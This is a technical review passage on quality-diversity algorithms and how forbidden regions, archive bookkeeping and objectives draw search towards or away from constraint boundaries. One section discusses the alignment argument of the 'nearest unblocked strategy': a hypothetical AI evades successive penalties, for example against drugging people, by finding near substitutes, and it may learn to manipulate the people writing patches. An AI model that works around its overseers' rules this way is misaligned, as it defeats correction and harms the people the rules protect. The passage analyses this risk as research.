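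In a population that both selects for novelty and replaces its parents, a parent at the edge gets a higher score but loses more of its children. Whether the population moves towards the edge or away from it depends on how strongly novelty affects selection and how often ordinary mutations cross the boundary.

### Curiosity scores

Selection by past success favours parents whose earlier children entered the archive. In the version that Cully and Demiris tested, a parent's curiosity score starts at zero, rises by 1 when a child enters and falls by 0.5 when a child fails. If a proportion p of its children enter, the average change per child is

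1 × p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

The score rises as long as more than a third of the children succeed.

For a parent on the edge of the block, one child in four is forbidden. The effect of these children on the score depends on how the program records them. If q is the chance that a permitted child enters the archive, p is q for an ordinary cell. For an edge cell, it is 0.75q if forbidden children count as failures and 0.25 + 0.75q if they count as successes. The average change in the score per child is then:

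| Chance that a permitted child enters | Ordinary cell | Edge cell, forbidden child counts as failure | Edge cell, forbidden child counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| 10% | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0% | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.13 |

When forbidden children count as failures, the search moves away from the edge. The effect is strongest while permitted children often succeed, because a forbidden child then takes the place of one that would probably have succeeded. The effect disappears late in the run, when almost nothing enters the archive.

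When children that land in forbidden cells count as successes, the search moves towards the edge, and more so as the archive fills. Once nothing new enters the archive, an ordinary parent loses half a point of curiosity per child, but a parent with a forbidden cell on one of its four sides loses only an eighth on average. A parent with forbidden cells on two sides would gain at least a quarter of a point per child indefinitely, because half of its children would count as successes. Selection by curiosity normally shifts away from a region that has stopped producing anything new, but a forbidden cell never fills, so children that land there can keep counting as new.

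In the pseudocode by Cully and Demiris, the parent gets its reward only if the routine that adds solutions to the archive returns "true". A routine that rejects forbidden candidates would return "false" and count them as failures. But a designer might let the program store every candidate and then delete the forbidden ones in a later step. The parent would keep its reward, the cell would be empty again, and the next forbidden candidate would earn another reward. Both programs would produce archives without forbidden solutions, but the second would concentrate its search on the edge, which the first would avoid.

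The same could happen in FI-MAP-Elites, which keeps separate archives for feasible and infeasible solutions. If the program counts an entry into either archive as a success, it can reward parents near the boundary for both their allowed and their forbidden children.

### Emitters

CMA-ME relies more heavily on past success, because each of its emitters shifts its whole sampling distribution towards candidates that did well. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) describes an "improvement emitter" that ranks candidates that filled an empty cell above those that improved a filled one, and ignores the rest. If no candidate in a batch changed the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

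This preference for new cells makes the method good at exploring. On a test problem with 20 variables, improvement emitters filled 59.5 percent of the cells, compared with 40.4 percent for MAP-Elites. The preference also makes the treatment of closed cells important.

An emitter near the boundary might draw 37 candidates, the batch size on that test problem. Five land in forbidden cells, three improve permitted cells and the other 29 improve nothing. If the program counts the five as failures, the emitter adapts only to the three permitted candidates and its centre moves towards them. If the program counts the five as discoveries because their cells are empty, they rank as the top five and pull the centre into the forbidden region. The next batch probably contains more forbidden candidates as a result.

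The process reinforces itself because the closed cells never fill. Once the whole batch falls in these cells, all 37 candidates count as discoveries, and the emitter ranks them by score alone. It then behaves like an ordinary optimiser searching for the best forbidden solution. The restart rule doesn't help because every batch appears to have succeeded.

With the correct bookkeeping, the restart rule moves emitters away from the edge. If each candidate has a 2 percent chance of improving the archive, a batch of 37 has a 47 percent chance of producing no improvement and triggering a restart. If half of the candidates are forbidden, the chance of improvement falls to 1 percent and the chance of a restart rises to 69 percent. The emitter then restarts from an elite chosen uniformly from the archive, so it is no more likely than MAP-Elites to select an edge cell.

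In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021), which uses improvement emitters to generate environments, an emitter restarts when a full batch leaves the archive unchanged. Under this rule, a rejected candidate counts as a failure. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* notes that the acceptance thresholds of CMA-MAE change how often emitters restart. If these thresholds let more candidates change the archive, an emitter near the edge would stay there longer.

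Fontaine and colleagues also tested a "random direction emitter", which picks a direction on the map and ranks candidates by how far they have moved that way. If its ranking includes rejected candidates, an emitter pointed at a forbidden region will move into it, because the forbidden candidates have moved furthest that way. Unlike the faulty improvement emitter, it would restart with a new direction after a batch that didn't change the archive.

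In software, emitters and archives are usually separate components. *pyribs* (2023) describes a Python library in which a scheduler gets solutions from emitters, the user evaluates them, and the emitters adapt to the information that the archive returns. A designer who adds a prohibition to such a system therefore has to change both what the archive stores and what it returns about a forbidden candidate.

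### Descriptors outside the grid

A program needs a rule for handling forbidden candidates even if its designer tries to forbid a region by leaving it off the grid. For example, if x may not exceed 0.6 and the grid covers only the values from 0 to 0.6, the search can still produce a candidate at 0.9, which has no cell.

*GridArchive*, in the Python library DIGNEApy (Marrero, 2024), assigns a candidate outside the permitted range to the nearest border cell. The program calculates a cell number from the descriptor and then clips it to the available cell numbers. For example, if six cells numbered 0 to 5 cover the range from 0 to 0.6, a candidate at 0.35 gets number 3. A candidate at 0.9 would get number 9, which the program reduces to 5. Clipping has a legitimate purpose, because a candidate at exactly 0.6 would otherwise get number 6 and have no cell. Marrero modelled the code on the grid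 archive in pyribs.

Each cell holds only one elite, so solutions clipped into the border cell compete for that position rather than accumulate, and a forbidden solution can take it. If the score is x and x can go up to 1, the last cell will eventually hold the solution at x = 1, the most serious violation possible. The archive's map would show six filled cells, all apparently within the limit.

The misfiled elite also becomes a parent. If each mutation moves x up or down by 0.1 and x can't go above 1, all of the elite's children are forbidden. One parent in six comes from that cell, so the crossing rate is 16.7 percent. If the program instead rejected candidates above 0.6, the last cell would hold the solution at 0.6. Only half of that solution's children would be forbidden, so the crossing rate would be 8.3 percent.

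On a map with two descriptors, clipping places candidates that lie directly beyond a border cell in that cell, and candidates that are out of range on both descriptors in the nearest corner cell. Clipping does not affect a hole in the middle of the grid, because the descriptors there are within range.

Archives that assign candidates to the nearest cell centre can have the same problem, even when the forbidden cells have been removed. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis describe this method, which uses the straight-line distance between a solution's descriptor and the centre of each cell. If a designer closes the block in our example by deleting its 16 centres, a candidate inside the block is assigned to the nearest remaining centre, which belongs to one of the 16 edge cells. All the forbidden candidates then compete for those cells. If they score higher than the permitted elites, they could take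 over every edge cell and supply 19 percent of all parents.

The test problem that Fontaine and colleagues used instead moves candidates that overshoot a limit back towards the middle of the map. Each descriptor is a sum of variables that should lie between −5.12 and 5.12, and a variable x outside this range contributes 5.12/x rather than x. A value of 6 therefore contributes only about 0.85.

*Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) explains that traditional MAP-Elites needs a descriptor range fixed in advance, and that unstructured archives are useful when the range is unknown. An unstructured archive has no border cell to collect stray candidates, but it also has no built-in limit. Unless the program tests candidates against the rule before storing them, it would store a candidate at 0.9 as a new kind of solution, and probably a novel one.

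## Does the objective pull solutions to the edge?

A score can pull a search to the edge of a forbidden region even if the search doesn't select for novelty. If the score keeps rising towards the region, the best permitted solution lies on the boundary, because any solution further away could improve by moving closer. Liapis and colleagues give the example of a machine part that is cheap because its risk of failure is just below the safety threshold.

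### Active constraints

A constraint g(x) ≤ 0 is active at a solution where g(x) = 0. If x may not exceed 0.6, then g(x) = x − 0.6, and the constraint is active at 0.6 but inactive at 0.5. Where no constraint is active, a solution can move slightly in any direction without violating one, so it can be the best only if no small move improves the score.

Active constraints are common in test problems. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) lists the number of active constraints at the best known solution of 24 problems. Equality constraints are always active, so only the 13 problems without them are informative. The paper lists at least one active constraint for 10 of these. The correct count is 11, because problem g19 is listed as having none, but substituting its published solution into the formulas gives zero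 for all five constraints. The share may be lower in practice, since designers of constraint-handling tests have a reason to choose problems where the constraints matter.

A tiny forbidden region can still determine the best solution. In problem g02, 99.9971 percent of the search space is permitted, but the best known solution lies almost exactly on the boundary of the forbidden region.

### Searching the edge on purpose

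Schoenauer and Michalewicz (1996), in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, proposed searching only the boundary of the feasible region. They thought that evolutionary algorithms often did badly on constrained problems because the algorithms couldn't search precisely near this boundary. An older technique, strategic oscillation, crosses the boundary back and forth by tightening and relaxing penalties. Schoenauer and Michalewicz described variation operators that stay on the boundary, which also reduces the search space by one dimension.

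One of their examples was the problem now known as g02. It has 20 variables between 0 and 10, whose product must be at least 0.75. On the boundary, the product is exactly 0.75, and three simple rules keep it there:

1. To create a starting solution, the algorithm fills in the variables in pairs, making the second the inverse of the first. It then multiplies the last variable by 0.75.
2. In crossover, parents x and y produce a child whose i-th variable is xᵢ^α × yᵢ^(1−α), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. The child's product is 0.75^α × 0.75^(1−α) = 0.75.
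3. In mutation, the algorithm multiplies one variable by a random factor q and another by 1/q.

With two variables, for example, crossing the parents (1.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 3) with α = 0.5 gives a child at about (0.61, 1.22). Mutating the first parent with q = 2 gives (3, 0.25). The coordinates of each point multiply to 0.75, apart from rounding.

With a population of 30, every run reached a score of 0.80 in fewer than 4,000 generations. The best result was 0.803553, close to the best value that Liang and colleagues later reported, 0.803619. An earlier genetic algorithm with a penalty had reached about 0.76, but it used only 20,000 evaluations. Since 4,000 generations of 30 solutions can take up to 120,000, the extra evaluations may explain part of the improvement.

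The method requires a designer to know which constraint is active at the best solution and to have a convenient formula for it. Schoenauer and Michalewicz ignored a second constraint in the same problem because it has no effect near the best solutions. For more complicated surfaces, they describe several ways to build similar operators, but the calculations are often impractical.

Every candidate in this search is at the edge, but the crossing rate is zero because the operators never produce forbidden candidates. Being close to a forbidden region is therefore a separate problem from entering it. Being close is harmless if the rule is exactly right, but if the limit should have been slightly stricter, every candidate is unacceptable.

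### One elite in six, or all of them

An archive can reduce the pull of the objective or reproduce it in every cell, depending on the descriptors. Suppose that the score is x, that every x above 0.6 is forbidden, and that each mutation moves x up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. The algorithm discards forbidden children. Once the search has settled, the results are:

| Search | Where the solutions end up | Share at the edge | Crossing rate |
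|---|---|---|---|
| One population, no archive | All at 0.6 | All | 50% |
| Archive with cells of width 0.1 along x | Near 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 1 in 6 | 8.3% |
| Archive sorted by colour, which is unrelated to x | All at 0.6 | All | 50% |

In the archive sorted by x, the score still pulls each elite upwards, but only to the top of its own cell. A solution at 0.6 cannot replace the one near 0.4 because they are in different cells.

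In the archive sorted by colour, each cell is a small single-objective search, and progress in one cell can also move other cells toward the edge. If a red solution at x = 0.6 has a blue child at x = 0.6, the child immediately replaces any blue elite with a lower x.

The same would happen in an archive of robots sorted by height and weight if a rule limited motor power and more power always made a robot faster. The elite in every cell would use the maximum permitted power. If motor power were one of the descriptors, only the cells in the highest permitted power range would hold robots at the limit.

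*An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* notes that descriptors are typically unaligned with quality. Typical descriptors are therefore unlikely to capture a forbidden property that raises the score, so most archives are probably more like the colour example than the example sorted by x.

### An archive sorted by the limited quantity

In *Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for the Knapsack Problem*, Nikfarjam, Do and Neumann (2022) used the constrained quantity as a descriptor. The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total profit without exceeding a weight limit. One axis of their grid was the total weight, from zero to the limit, and the other was the index of the last item chosen from a numbered list. The algorithm discarded selections over the limit. The most profitable elites were close to the weight limit, while other cells kept lighter and less profitable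 ones.

The lighter elites help the search find the best solution. Nikfarjam and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds an optimal selection in at most e(C + 1)n³ expected evaluations, where C is the weight limit, n is the number of items and e is about 2.72. The proof assumes that all weights are whole numbers and that each unit of weight has its own cells. The archive always keeps the first part of some optimal selection, and the search can complete it one item at a time.

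Wider cells can break this process, because the pull towards heavier selections then acts inside each cell. Suppose the limit is 10 and the optimal selection combines a first part of weight 4 and profit 8 with other items that weigh 6 in total. If weights 4 and 5 share a cell, a selection with weight 5 and profit 9 can replace the first part. Adding the other items then brings the weight to 11, over the limit.

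In one test problem, every item weighed between 1,000 and 1,010 and the limit was 4,567. Four items weigh at most 4,040, so every selection of four is at least 527 below the limit. But adding any fifth item would put the total over the limit, so all these selections are at the edge of the permitted region.

Nikfarjam and colleagues also tested a version that sorted selections into cells by profit and kept the lightest in each. This reverses the pull for permitted selections, which move away from the weight limit as the search finds lighter ones. This version checked the limit only when recording the best solution found so far, so the archive also stored overweight selections, which move towards the limit as they get lighter.

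### Do elites share the same traits?

In the colour example, all elites end up with the same x even though they differ in colour. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, looked for this kind of resemblance by comparing the elites' underlying variables rather than their descriptors. They used three tasks: a mathematical test function with 100 variables, a robotic arm with 12 joints and a six-legged robot with 36 control parameters.

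As the search progressed, the average distance from an elite to its nearest neighbour fell in all three tasks. The average similarity between all pairs of elites rose for the test function and the arm, but not for the six-legged robot, whose elites seemed to form several clusters. Good solutions of different kinds can therefore have similar parameters, but they don't always.

None of these tasks had a forbidden region, but we can work out how one would affect the test function. The test function's descriptors are the first two variables, and its score is highest when the running totals of the variables stay close to zero. The best solution in each cell therefore uses later variables to cancel out the first two and sets nearly all the rest to zero. If a rule required the 50th variable to be at least 1, the best solution in every cell would set it to exactly 1, which is the edge of the allowed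 region. If a rule capped the first variable, only the solutions in cells near the cap would be at the edge.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A related problem arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if an optimiser prefers option X and its programmers block X, the next-best option may be a close variant that falls just outside the block.

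The article imagines an AI system that has the goal of making people happy and plans to do so by giving them heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for this, so the system plans to give people cocaine instead. They penalise all listed drugs, and it looks for a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each patch works until the system becomes capable enough to find another option.

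An active constraint isn't a problem in itself, because a solution exactly at the limit may be what the designer wants. Yudkowsky's argument concerns rules that don't cover everything they were meant to forbid. Suppose the designer in our example sets the limit at 0.6 when everything above 0.55 is harmful. The single population and the colour archive then contain only harmful solutions, while the archive sorted by x contains one harmful solution in six.

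The argument depends on three premises:

- **The search finds substitutes.** When the search cannot use X, it may find a similar option that does well by the same criterion. An archive weakens this premise if its descriptors capture the forbidden property, because most cells then hold solutions far from X. Otherwise it can make the problem worse. A colour archive with 500 cells would return 500 near misses instead of one.
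- **The domain is rich.** The programmers can't be sure that they have described all the relevant neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, they can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. A grid also has a finite list of cells, but each cell can contain countless solutions that differ in ways the descriptors don't measure. An archive therefore leaves this premise in place unless the descriptors define the forbidden region exactly.
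- **The programmers can't specify exactly what they value.** A chess program can recognise checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. An archive doesn't help here, because sorting solutions into cells doesn't correct a score that leaves something out.

The substitute also has to be near X. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that the blocked behaviour probably had a high value, so other high-value behaviours are likely to be close to it. This is plausible if the score changes gradually, but the next-best solution can also be far away.

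A comment on that post gives a real example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and won the game's 1981 tournament, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. One of its tactics was to use warships as fuel tenders and swap them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. One of the loopholes that followed was a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet. Both tactics deal with damaged ships, which fits the argument. But Lenat wrote that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed, so some of the later tactics may have come from the rule change itself.

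### Replies to the argument

*nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that a system should learn the general rule behind its patches. If programmers forbid a cleaning robot from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. The post leaves open whether a system would learn the intended rule or learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. A commenter adds that preferring simple rules helps only if the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of its rewards.

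In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul agrees that adding penalties to an explicit goal looks hopeless, but he therefore expects sensible designers to build something else. The article's author replies that the proposed alternatives would probably maximise something too. An ordinary quality-diversity algorithm has an explicit score, so Paul's argument gives little reason to think it avoids this problem.

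Another alternative is the assistance game, in which a system tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that is about to take the children to the park when their mother blocks the door. The robot treats this as evidence that she doesn't want them to go, so it has no reason to look for another exit. In MAP-Elites, however, rejecting a candidate doesn't change how the algorithm scores the next one.

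Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference set of options instead of taking the best one. In our example, suppose the reference set is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and everything above 0.55 is harmful. A maximiser always picks 0.6. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks a value between 0.54 and 0.6, which is harmful 83 percent of the time. With q = 0.5, the range widens to 0.3 to 0.6 and the risk falls to 17 percent. Picking a random elite from the archive sorted by x carries the same one-in-six risk.

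### When the best solution lies well inside

If the score peaks well inside permitted space, the objective doesn't pull the search to the edge. Suppose the score is highest at x = 0.3 and falls steadily on both sides. The single population and every cell of the colour archive settle at 0.3. In the archive sorted by x, each elite moves to the side of its cell closest to 0.3, so even the last permitted cell holds a solution near 0.5. With steps of 0.05, none of the three searches produces forbidden candidates once it has settled.

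A prohibition can exclude far better solutions even when the best permitted one is well inside the permitted region. Liang and colleagues' problem g08 has two variables, and its best permitted solution, at about (1.23, 4.25), is in the interior and scores 0.096. The forbidden point (0.1, 0.1) scores about 597, more than 6,000 times as much. The problem is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that the next-best option must be close to the blocked one.

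On g08, Fioravanzo and Iacca's map of constraint violations would mark an infeasible cell as the best one. A designer would still have to look at the best feasible solution to see whether it is at the edge.

In g12, another of Liang and colleagues' problems, the best solution is the same with or without the prohibition. The permitted region consists of 729 separate spheres, each with a radius of 0.25. The score is highest at the centre of the middle sphere and falls with distance from that point. However, a search that takes small steps may get stuck in another sphere.

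An archive with one cell per sphere would have all but one of its elites on the edge, even though a search for the single best solution to the same problem would end away from it. The elite of the middle cell would sit at the centre of its sphere, but each of the other 728 would move to the point on its own sphere closest to the middle.

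## What have experiments measured near the edge?

The calculations so far predict that a search may gather at the edge of a forbidden region, avoid that edge or be unaffected by it, depending on the search's rules. Few experiments have tested this. The most detailed record comes from the 5,000-generation run of the two-population algorithm FI-2Pop.

### Two populations approach each other

Kimbrough and colleagues tracked this run on the Yuan problem, which has seven variables and nine upper limits on combinations of them. Each population had 50 members.

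They tracked the distance between the centres of the two populations, where a centre is the average of all the solutions in a population. If μ is the centre of the feasible population and ν the centre of the infeasible one, the distance is

d = (μ − ν)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ − ν)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. They calculated it from samples of both populations taken every 25 generations. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. With a single variable, this is the squared difference divided by the variance, so a gap of 2 counts as 0.25 if the variable's standard deviation is 4, and as 16 if it is 0.5. Without this scaling, a variable with large values would dominate the measure.

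The distances showed no clear pattern for about 25 generations. The feasible centre then settled, while the infeasible centre kept moving. Over the whole run the two centres got closer, mostly because the infeasible population moved.

The next table gives averages over blocks of 100 generations. A solution's violation is the total amount by which it exceeds the limits. The percentages are based on the 50 children each population produced per generation.

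| Generations | Average violation | Infeasible children of feasible parents | Feasible children of infeasible parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0.282 | 7.30 (14.6%) | 3.54 (7.1%) |
| 900–999 | 0.201 | 6.62 (13.2%) | 3.41 (6.8%) |
| 1,900–1,999 | 0.045 | 6.40 (12.8%) | 3.31 (6.6%) |
| 2,900–2,999 | 0.086 | 6.48 (13.0%) | 3.04 (6.1%) |
| 3,900–3,999 | 0.050 | 6.33 (12.7%) | 2.70 (5.4%) |
| 4,900–4,999 | 0.013 | 4.82 (9.6%) | 3.29 (6.6%) |

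In their discussion, Kimbrough and colleagues say that about 15 to 20 percent of the children of feasible parents were infeasible. Their counts are lower, starting at 14.6 percent and ending at 9.6 percent.

Feasible parents had fewer infeasible children even as the two populations moved closer to the boundary. A likely reason is that the algorithm shrinks the mutations of continuous variables during the run. Smaller mutations narrow the zone from which a child can cross the boundary, so a population can move closer to a forbidden region and still enter it less often.

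The fall in average violation is expected, because FI-2Pop selects infeasible solutions that break the rules as little as possible. But that criterion doesn't favour any part of the boundary, so it doesn't explain why the infeasible population gathered on the stretch next to the feasible population. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this to migration. The feasible population clusters near its best solution and keeps producing children just across the nearest part of the boundary, where they join the infeasible population.

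Most infeasible solutions late in the run were probably even closer to the boundary than the averages suggest. In generation 4,995 the average violation was about 0.000003, and one generation later it was 0.016. One new solution with a violation of 0.8 among 50 solutions would explain the jump.

The Yuan problem makes this kind of gathering very likely. We calculated that five of the nine constraints are active at the published optimum. Together they cap all three continuous variables, and raising any of the three would improve the score. The objective therefore pulls feasible solutions into a corner of the permitted region, and would do so under the death penalty as well.

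Kimbrough and colleagues describe the run as typical of their experience, and they saw much the same behaviour when they removed the initial feasible population. But it is one run on one problem whose optimum lies on the boundary. They didn't trace a search that discards infeasible solutions, so we can't tell from this run whether keeping them brought the feasible population any closer to the edge.

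### Robots that keep their distance

Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) got nearly the opposite result in a robot experiment, reported in *Trajectory First*. They trained a simulated robot to move a rod past six cylindrical obstacles to a goal line. They wanted ten policies (rules for choosing the robot's next movement) that do this in different ways.

The starting point was Domino, an existing method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Domino rewards each policy for differing from the policy most similar to it, as long as its own performance stays above a set share of the best achieved. Domino shares the aim of quality-diversity search but has no archive or cells.

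The program subtracted 100 points for contact with an obstacle, then clipped the reward for each time step to between −1 and 2, so any step with a collision scored −1. Under this penalty, most of Domino's ten policies took safe routes around the whole group of obstacles, and the ten together covered only a few distinct kinds of route.

Braun and colleagues explain that the penalty disconnects the routes from one another. A policy that passes a cylinder on the left can't gradually turn into one that passes on the right, because the policies in between would hit the cylinder. The grid with a closed column has the same difficulty.

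Their own method first searches over whole paths, represented as smooth curves, and then trains policies on the best of them. An evolutionary algorithm can jump from one route to another in this space. The method found more distinct routes through the obstacles than any alternative they tested. Across four tasks, its policies were about 1.5 times as diverse as those of the strongest alternative and performed about equally well.

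In another task, a robot arm has to press a button in a box and is penalized for touching any other part of the box. Braun and colleagues sharply increased this penalty to imitate a badly chosen reward. Domino's policies then stopped interacting with the button, and their rewards fell to nearly zero. The two-stage method's rewards also fell, but all its policies still pressed the button. A strong penalty can therefore drive a search away from permitted solutions near the boundary, even when the task can only be done there.

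Braun and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. Their evidence for the safe routes is a plot of the final paths, and they didn't measure how far those paths stayed from the obstacles.

### Why the two results differ

On the Yuan problem, the score keeps improving up to the limits, but in the rod experiment, the reward is for progress towards the goal line, and passing close to a cylinder adds nothing. The search for variety did favour policies that used the gaps between obstacles, but it rarely found those routes.

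Randomness also made it risky for the robot to move near the edge. A solution to the Yuan problem is a fixed list of numbers, so one barely within the limits is as feasible as any other. The robot's starting position, however, varied at random by up to 0.5 in each direction, and its movements were partly random during training. If a random sideways shift of up to 0.5 goes uncorrected, a path planned to pass 0.1 from an obstacle will collide 40 percent of the time, while one planned to pass at 0.5 will never collide. The penalty therefore also lowers the average reward of permitted paths near the obstacle.

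Plain MAP-Elites wouldn't get the same protection from uncertainty. It normally evaluates each candidate once, so a path that happens to avoid the obstacle in that one trial can enter the archive and stay there.

The algorithms also treated violations differently. FI-2Pop keeps infeasible solutions and breeds from those closest to the boundary, whereas Domino makes a policy less likely to repeat movements that led to collisions. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters most. But the results do show that constrained searches neither always gather at the edge nor always avoid it.

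### Tracing the obstacle on purpose

Some algorithms are designed to concentrate on the edge. Schoenauer and Michalewicz's boundary operators did this without producing forbidden candidates. The method in *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) approaches the edge from the forbidden side.

The RCCMO algorithm is for problems with several conflicting scores, such as the cost and strength of a bridge. The answer to such a problem is a set of solutions called the Pareto front, in which no score can improve without another getting worse. A constraint may form part of this front, block the way to it or have no effect on it. RCCMO estimates which of these is true of each constraint and largely ignores those it judges to have no effect.

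For each constraint, the algorithm keeps one population that looks for the best solutions under that constraint alone and another that collects solutions violating it. If a constraint blocks the way to the front, the algorithm breeds from the violators to trace the outline of the obstacle. It selects them as follows:

1. It pools the existing members with the new candidates and separates the violators from the rest. Solutions that satisfy the constraint only fill places for which there are too few violators.
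2. It ranks the violators by their scores and by their total violation, which favours good solutions close to the permitted region.
3. If there are more violators than places, it marks down those that are clearly worse than a solution in the main population.
4. If too many top-ranked violators remain, it reverses the scores and selects again. Otherwise the violators would crowd together where the scores are best. The reversal spreads them along the boundary.

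Sun and colleagues compared RCCMO with seven other algorithms on 63 test problems, with 30 runs per problem and 100,000 evaluations per run. RCCMO had an average rank of 2.14, where 1 is best, and the next best algorithm had 3.59. On real engineering problems, RCCMO again had the best average rank, at 3.21, but its lead was statistically significant over only two of the other algorithms.

They also removed parts of the algorithm to measure how much each contributed. Without the search from the forbidden side, RCCMO did significantly worse than the full algorithm on 22 of the 63 problems and better on 6, with no significant difference on the other 35. A version that searched only from the forbidden side did worse on 21 and better on 1. Searching from the forbidden side therefore worked best in combination with an ordinary search.

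The benefit of the tracing didn't depend simply on the size of the forbidden region. In one group of 14 problems with exceptionally large forbidden regions, removing the tracing made results worse on only 4 and better on 2. In two groups with more complicated constraints, removing it made results worse on 15 of the 24 problems.

Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the final solutions, not how close the violators stayed to the boundary. Their results show that a designer can gain from concentrating a search at the edge, but not whether an ordinary search would end up there. Like FI-2Pop, the method is unsuitable for enforcing a ban on producing something.

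### Novelty search at the limits of its space

Novelty selection should push a search toward any outer limit of the space until solutions there become crowded. Doncieux and colleagues studied what happens after a search reaches these limits, using three tasks. In the first, a wheeled robot drove through a maze, and the descriptor was the robot's final position. In the second, a two-jointed arm pushed a ball around a square arena, and the descriptor was the ball's final position. The third used a simple mathematical function.

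One experiment compared novelty search with a variant that settles at the border. The variant scores a candidate by its distance from the convex hull of all positions found so far, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. The score is positive outside the hull and negative inside.

To see how selection had changed the solutions, Doncieux and colleagues created 5,000 extra children from each member of the population in the two robot tasks and counted how many of 2,500 cells these children reached. Under novelty search, the coverage of the population's children as a whole soon reached its maximum and stayed there for the rest of the 1,000 generations. Under the variant, coverage sometimes grew at first but then fell considerably. Once the search reached the border, it favoured solutions whose children also stayed there.

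Even after novelty search had explored the whole space, surviving children landed far from their parents, and few solutions stayed in the population for long. Under the variant, these distances shrank sharply at the border, and the same solutions survived for a long time.

In a further test on the two robot tasks, Doncieux and colleagues restarted the population from random solutions and stopped updating the set of neighbours used to calculate novelty. The coverage of the children stayed low, but it recovered quickly when they restarted the population and kept updating the neighbours. This supports the prediction that crowding makes a search move elsewhere only if the program keeps recording where the search has been.

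Novelty selection may also raise the crossing rate without drawing the search to the edge, because it favours parents with widely scattered children. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, found a similar effect with a simulated robot arm that moves a block. They produced 30 children at each step and chose one as the next parent. The more strictly they selected for novelty, the more the children's behaviour varied after 50 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Such parents could produce children inside a forbidden region even when they are far from its edge themselves.

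Doncieux and colleagues used physical limits in their experiments. When a robot drives into a wall, it stops and the program records a valid position beside the wall, whereas an algorithm may discard a candidate that enters a forbidden region. They also measured where test children landed, but not how much of the search took place near the border. Their results therefore only partly show what happens near the edge of a forbidden region.

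### The missing experiment

We found no study that plots the evaluations of a MAP-Elites run against their distance from an excluded cell, although we searched only preprints. Such an experiment would need little computation on a fast simulated task with two descriptors and a block of forbidden cells in the middle of the grid.

The obvious comparison is between a run with the block open and one with it closed. But closing the block makes two changes at once, since it removes the parents inside the block and leaves its cells permanently empty. Further conditions can separate these effects:

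- **Open:** the block has no special status.
- **Sterile:** the archive stores solutions in the block but never breeds from them.
- **Closed:** the algorithm evaluates candidates that land in the block, records them in a log and discards them.
- **Walled:** a physical obstacle makes the block unreachable, such as a solid block in a maze.

Comparing the open and sterile runs shows the effect of losing parents, and comparing the sterile and closed runs shows the effect of cells that never fill. The walled run tests whether findings about physical limits also apply to prohibitions. It would also help detect a more general problem with MAP-Elites grids, which search discontinuous and oddly shaped descriptor spaces poorly, according to *Dominated Novelty Search*.

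Each condition needs several ways of selecting parents. Uniform selection is the baseline, and novelty selection is the main suspected cause of effects near the edge. Selection by past success needs two versions, one counting discarded children as failures and the other counting them as successes. A population that replaces its parents would test whether discarded children drive a search away from the edge.

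Designers have good reasons not to select parents uniformly. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) treats choosing a parent like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, and balances elites whose children tend to survive against elites that have rarely been selected. Every rule it tested that favoured new or rarely selected elites did better than uniform selection. Mouret and Clune also list a preference for cells near low-performing areas as a possible variant. If a program recorded forbidden cells as low-performing, this preference would directly favour cells near the edge.

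The score should be unrelated to position in some runs, rise towards the block in others and fall towards it in the rest. Four conditions, five selection methods and three scores make 60 combinations, so 20 runs of each would total 1,200.

For every candidate, the program should log the parent's cell, the candidate's cell and whether the algorithm discarded the candidate. The main result would be a plot of the share of parents at each distance from the block. For the open run, the plot should count only parents outside the block, so that the shares are comparable. The program should also record how far each elite is from the exact boundary, because a score can pull solutions towards the forbidden side of their cells.

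Gašperov and Đurasević describe a table that would help to interpret the crossing rate. Its entry tᵢⱼ is the probability that a parent in cell i has a child in cell j, estimated from a MAP-Elites run. If pᵢ is the share of parents that come from cell i, then

crossing rate = the sum of pᵢ × tᵢⱼ over all parent cells i and all forbidden cells j

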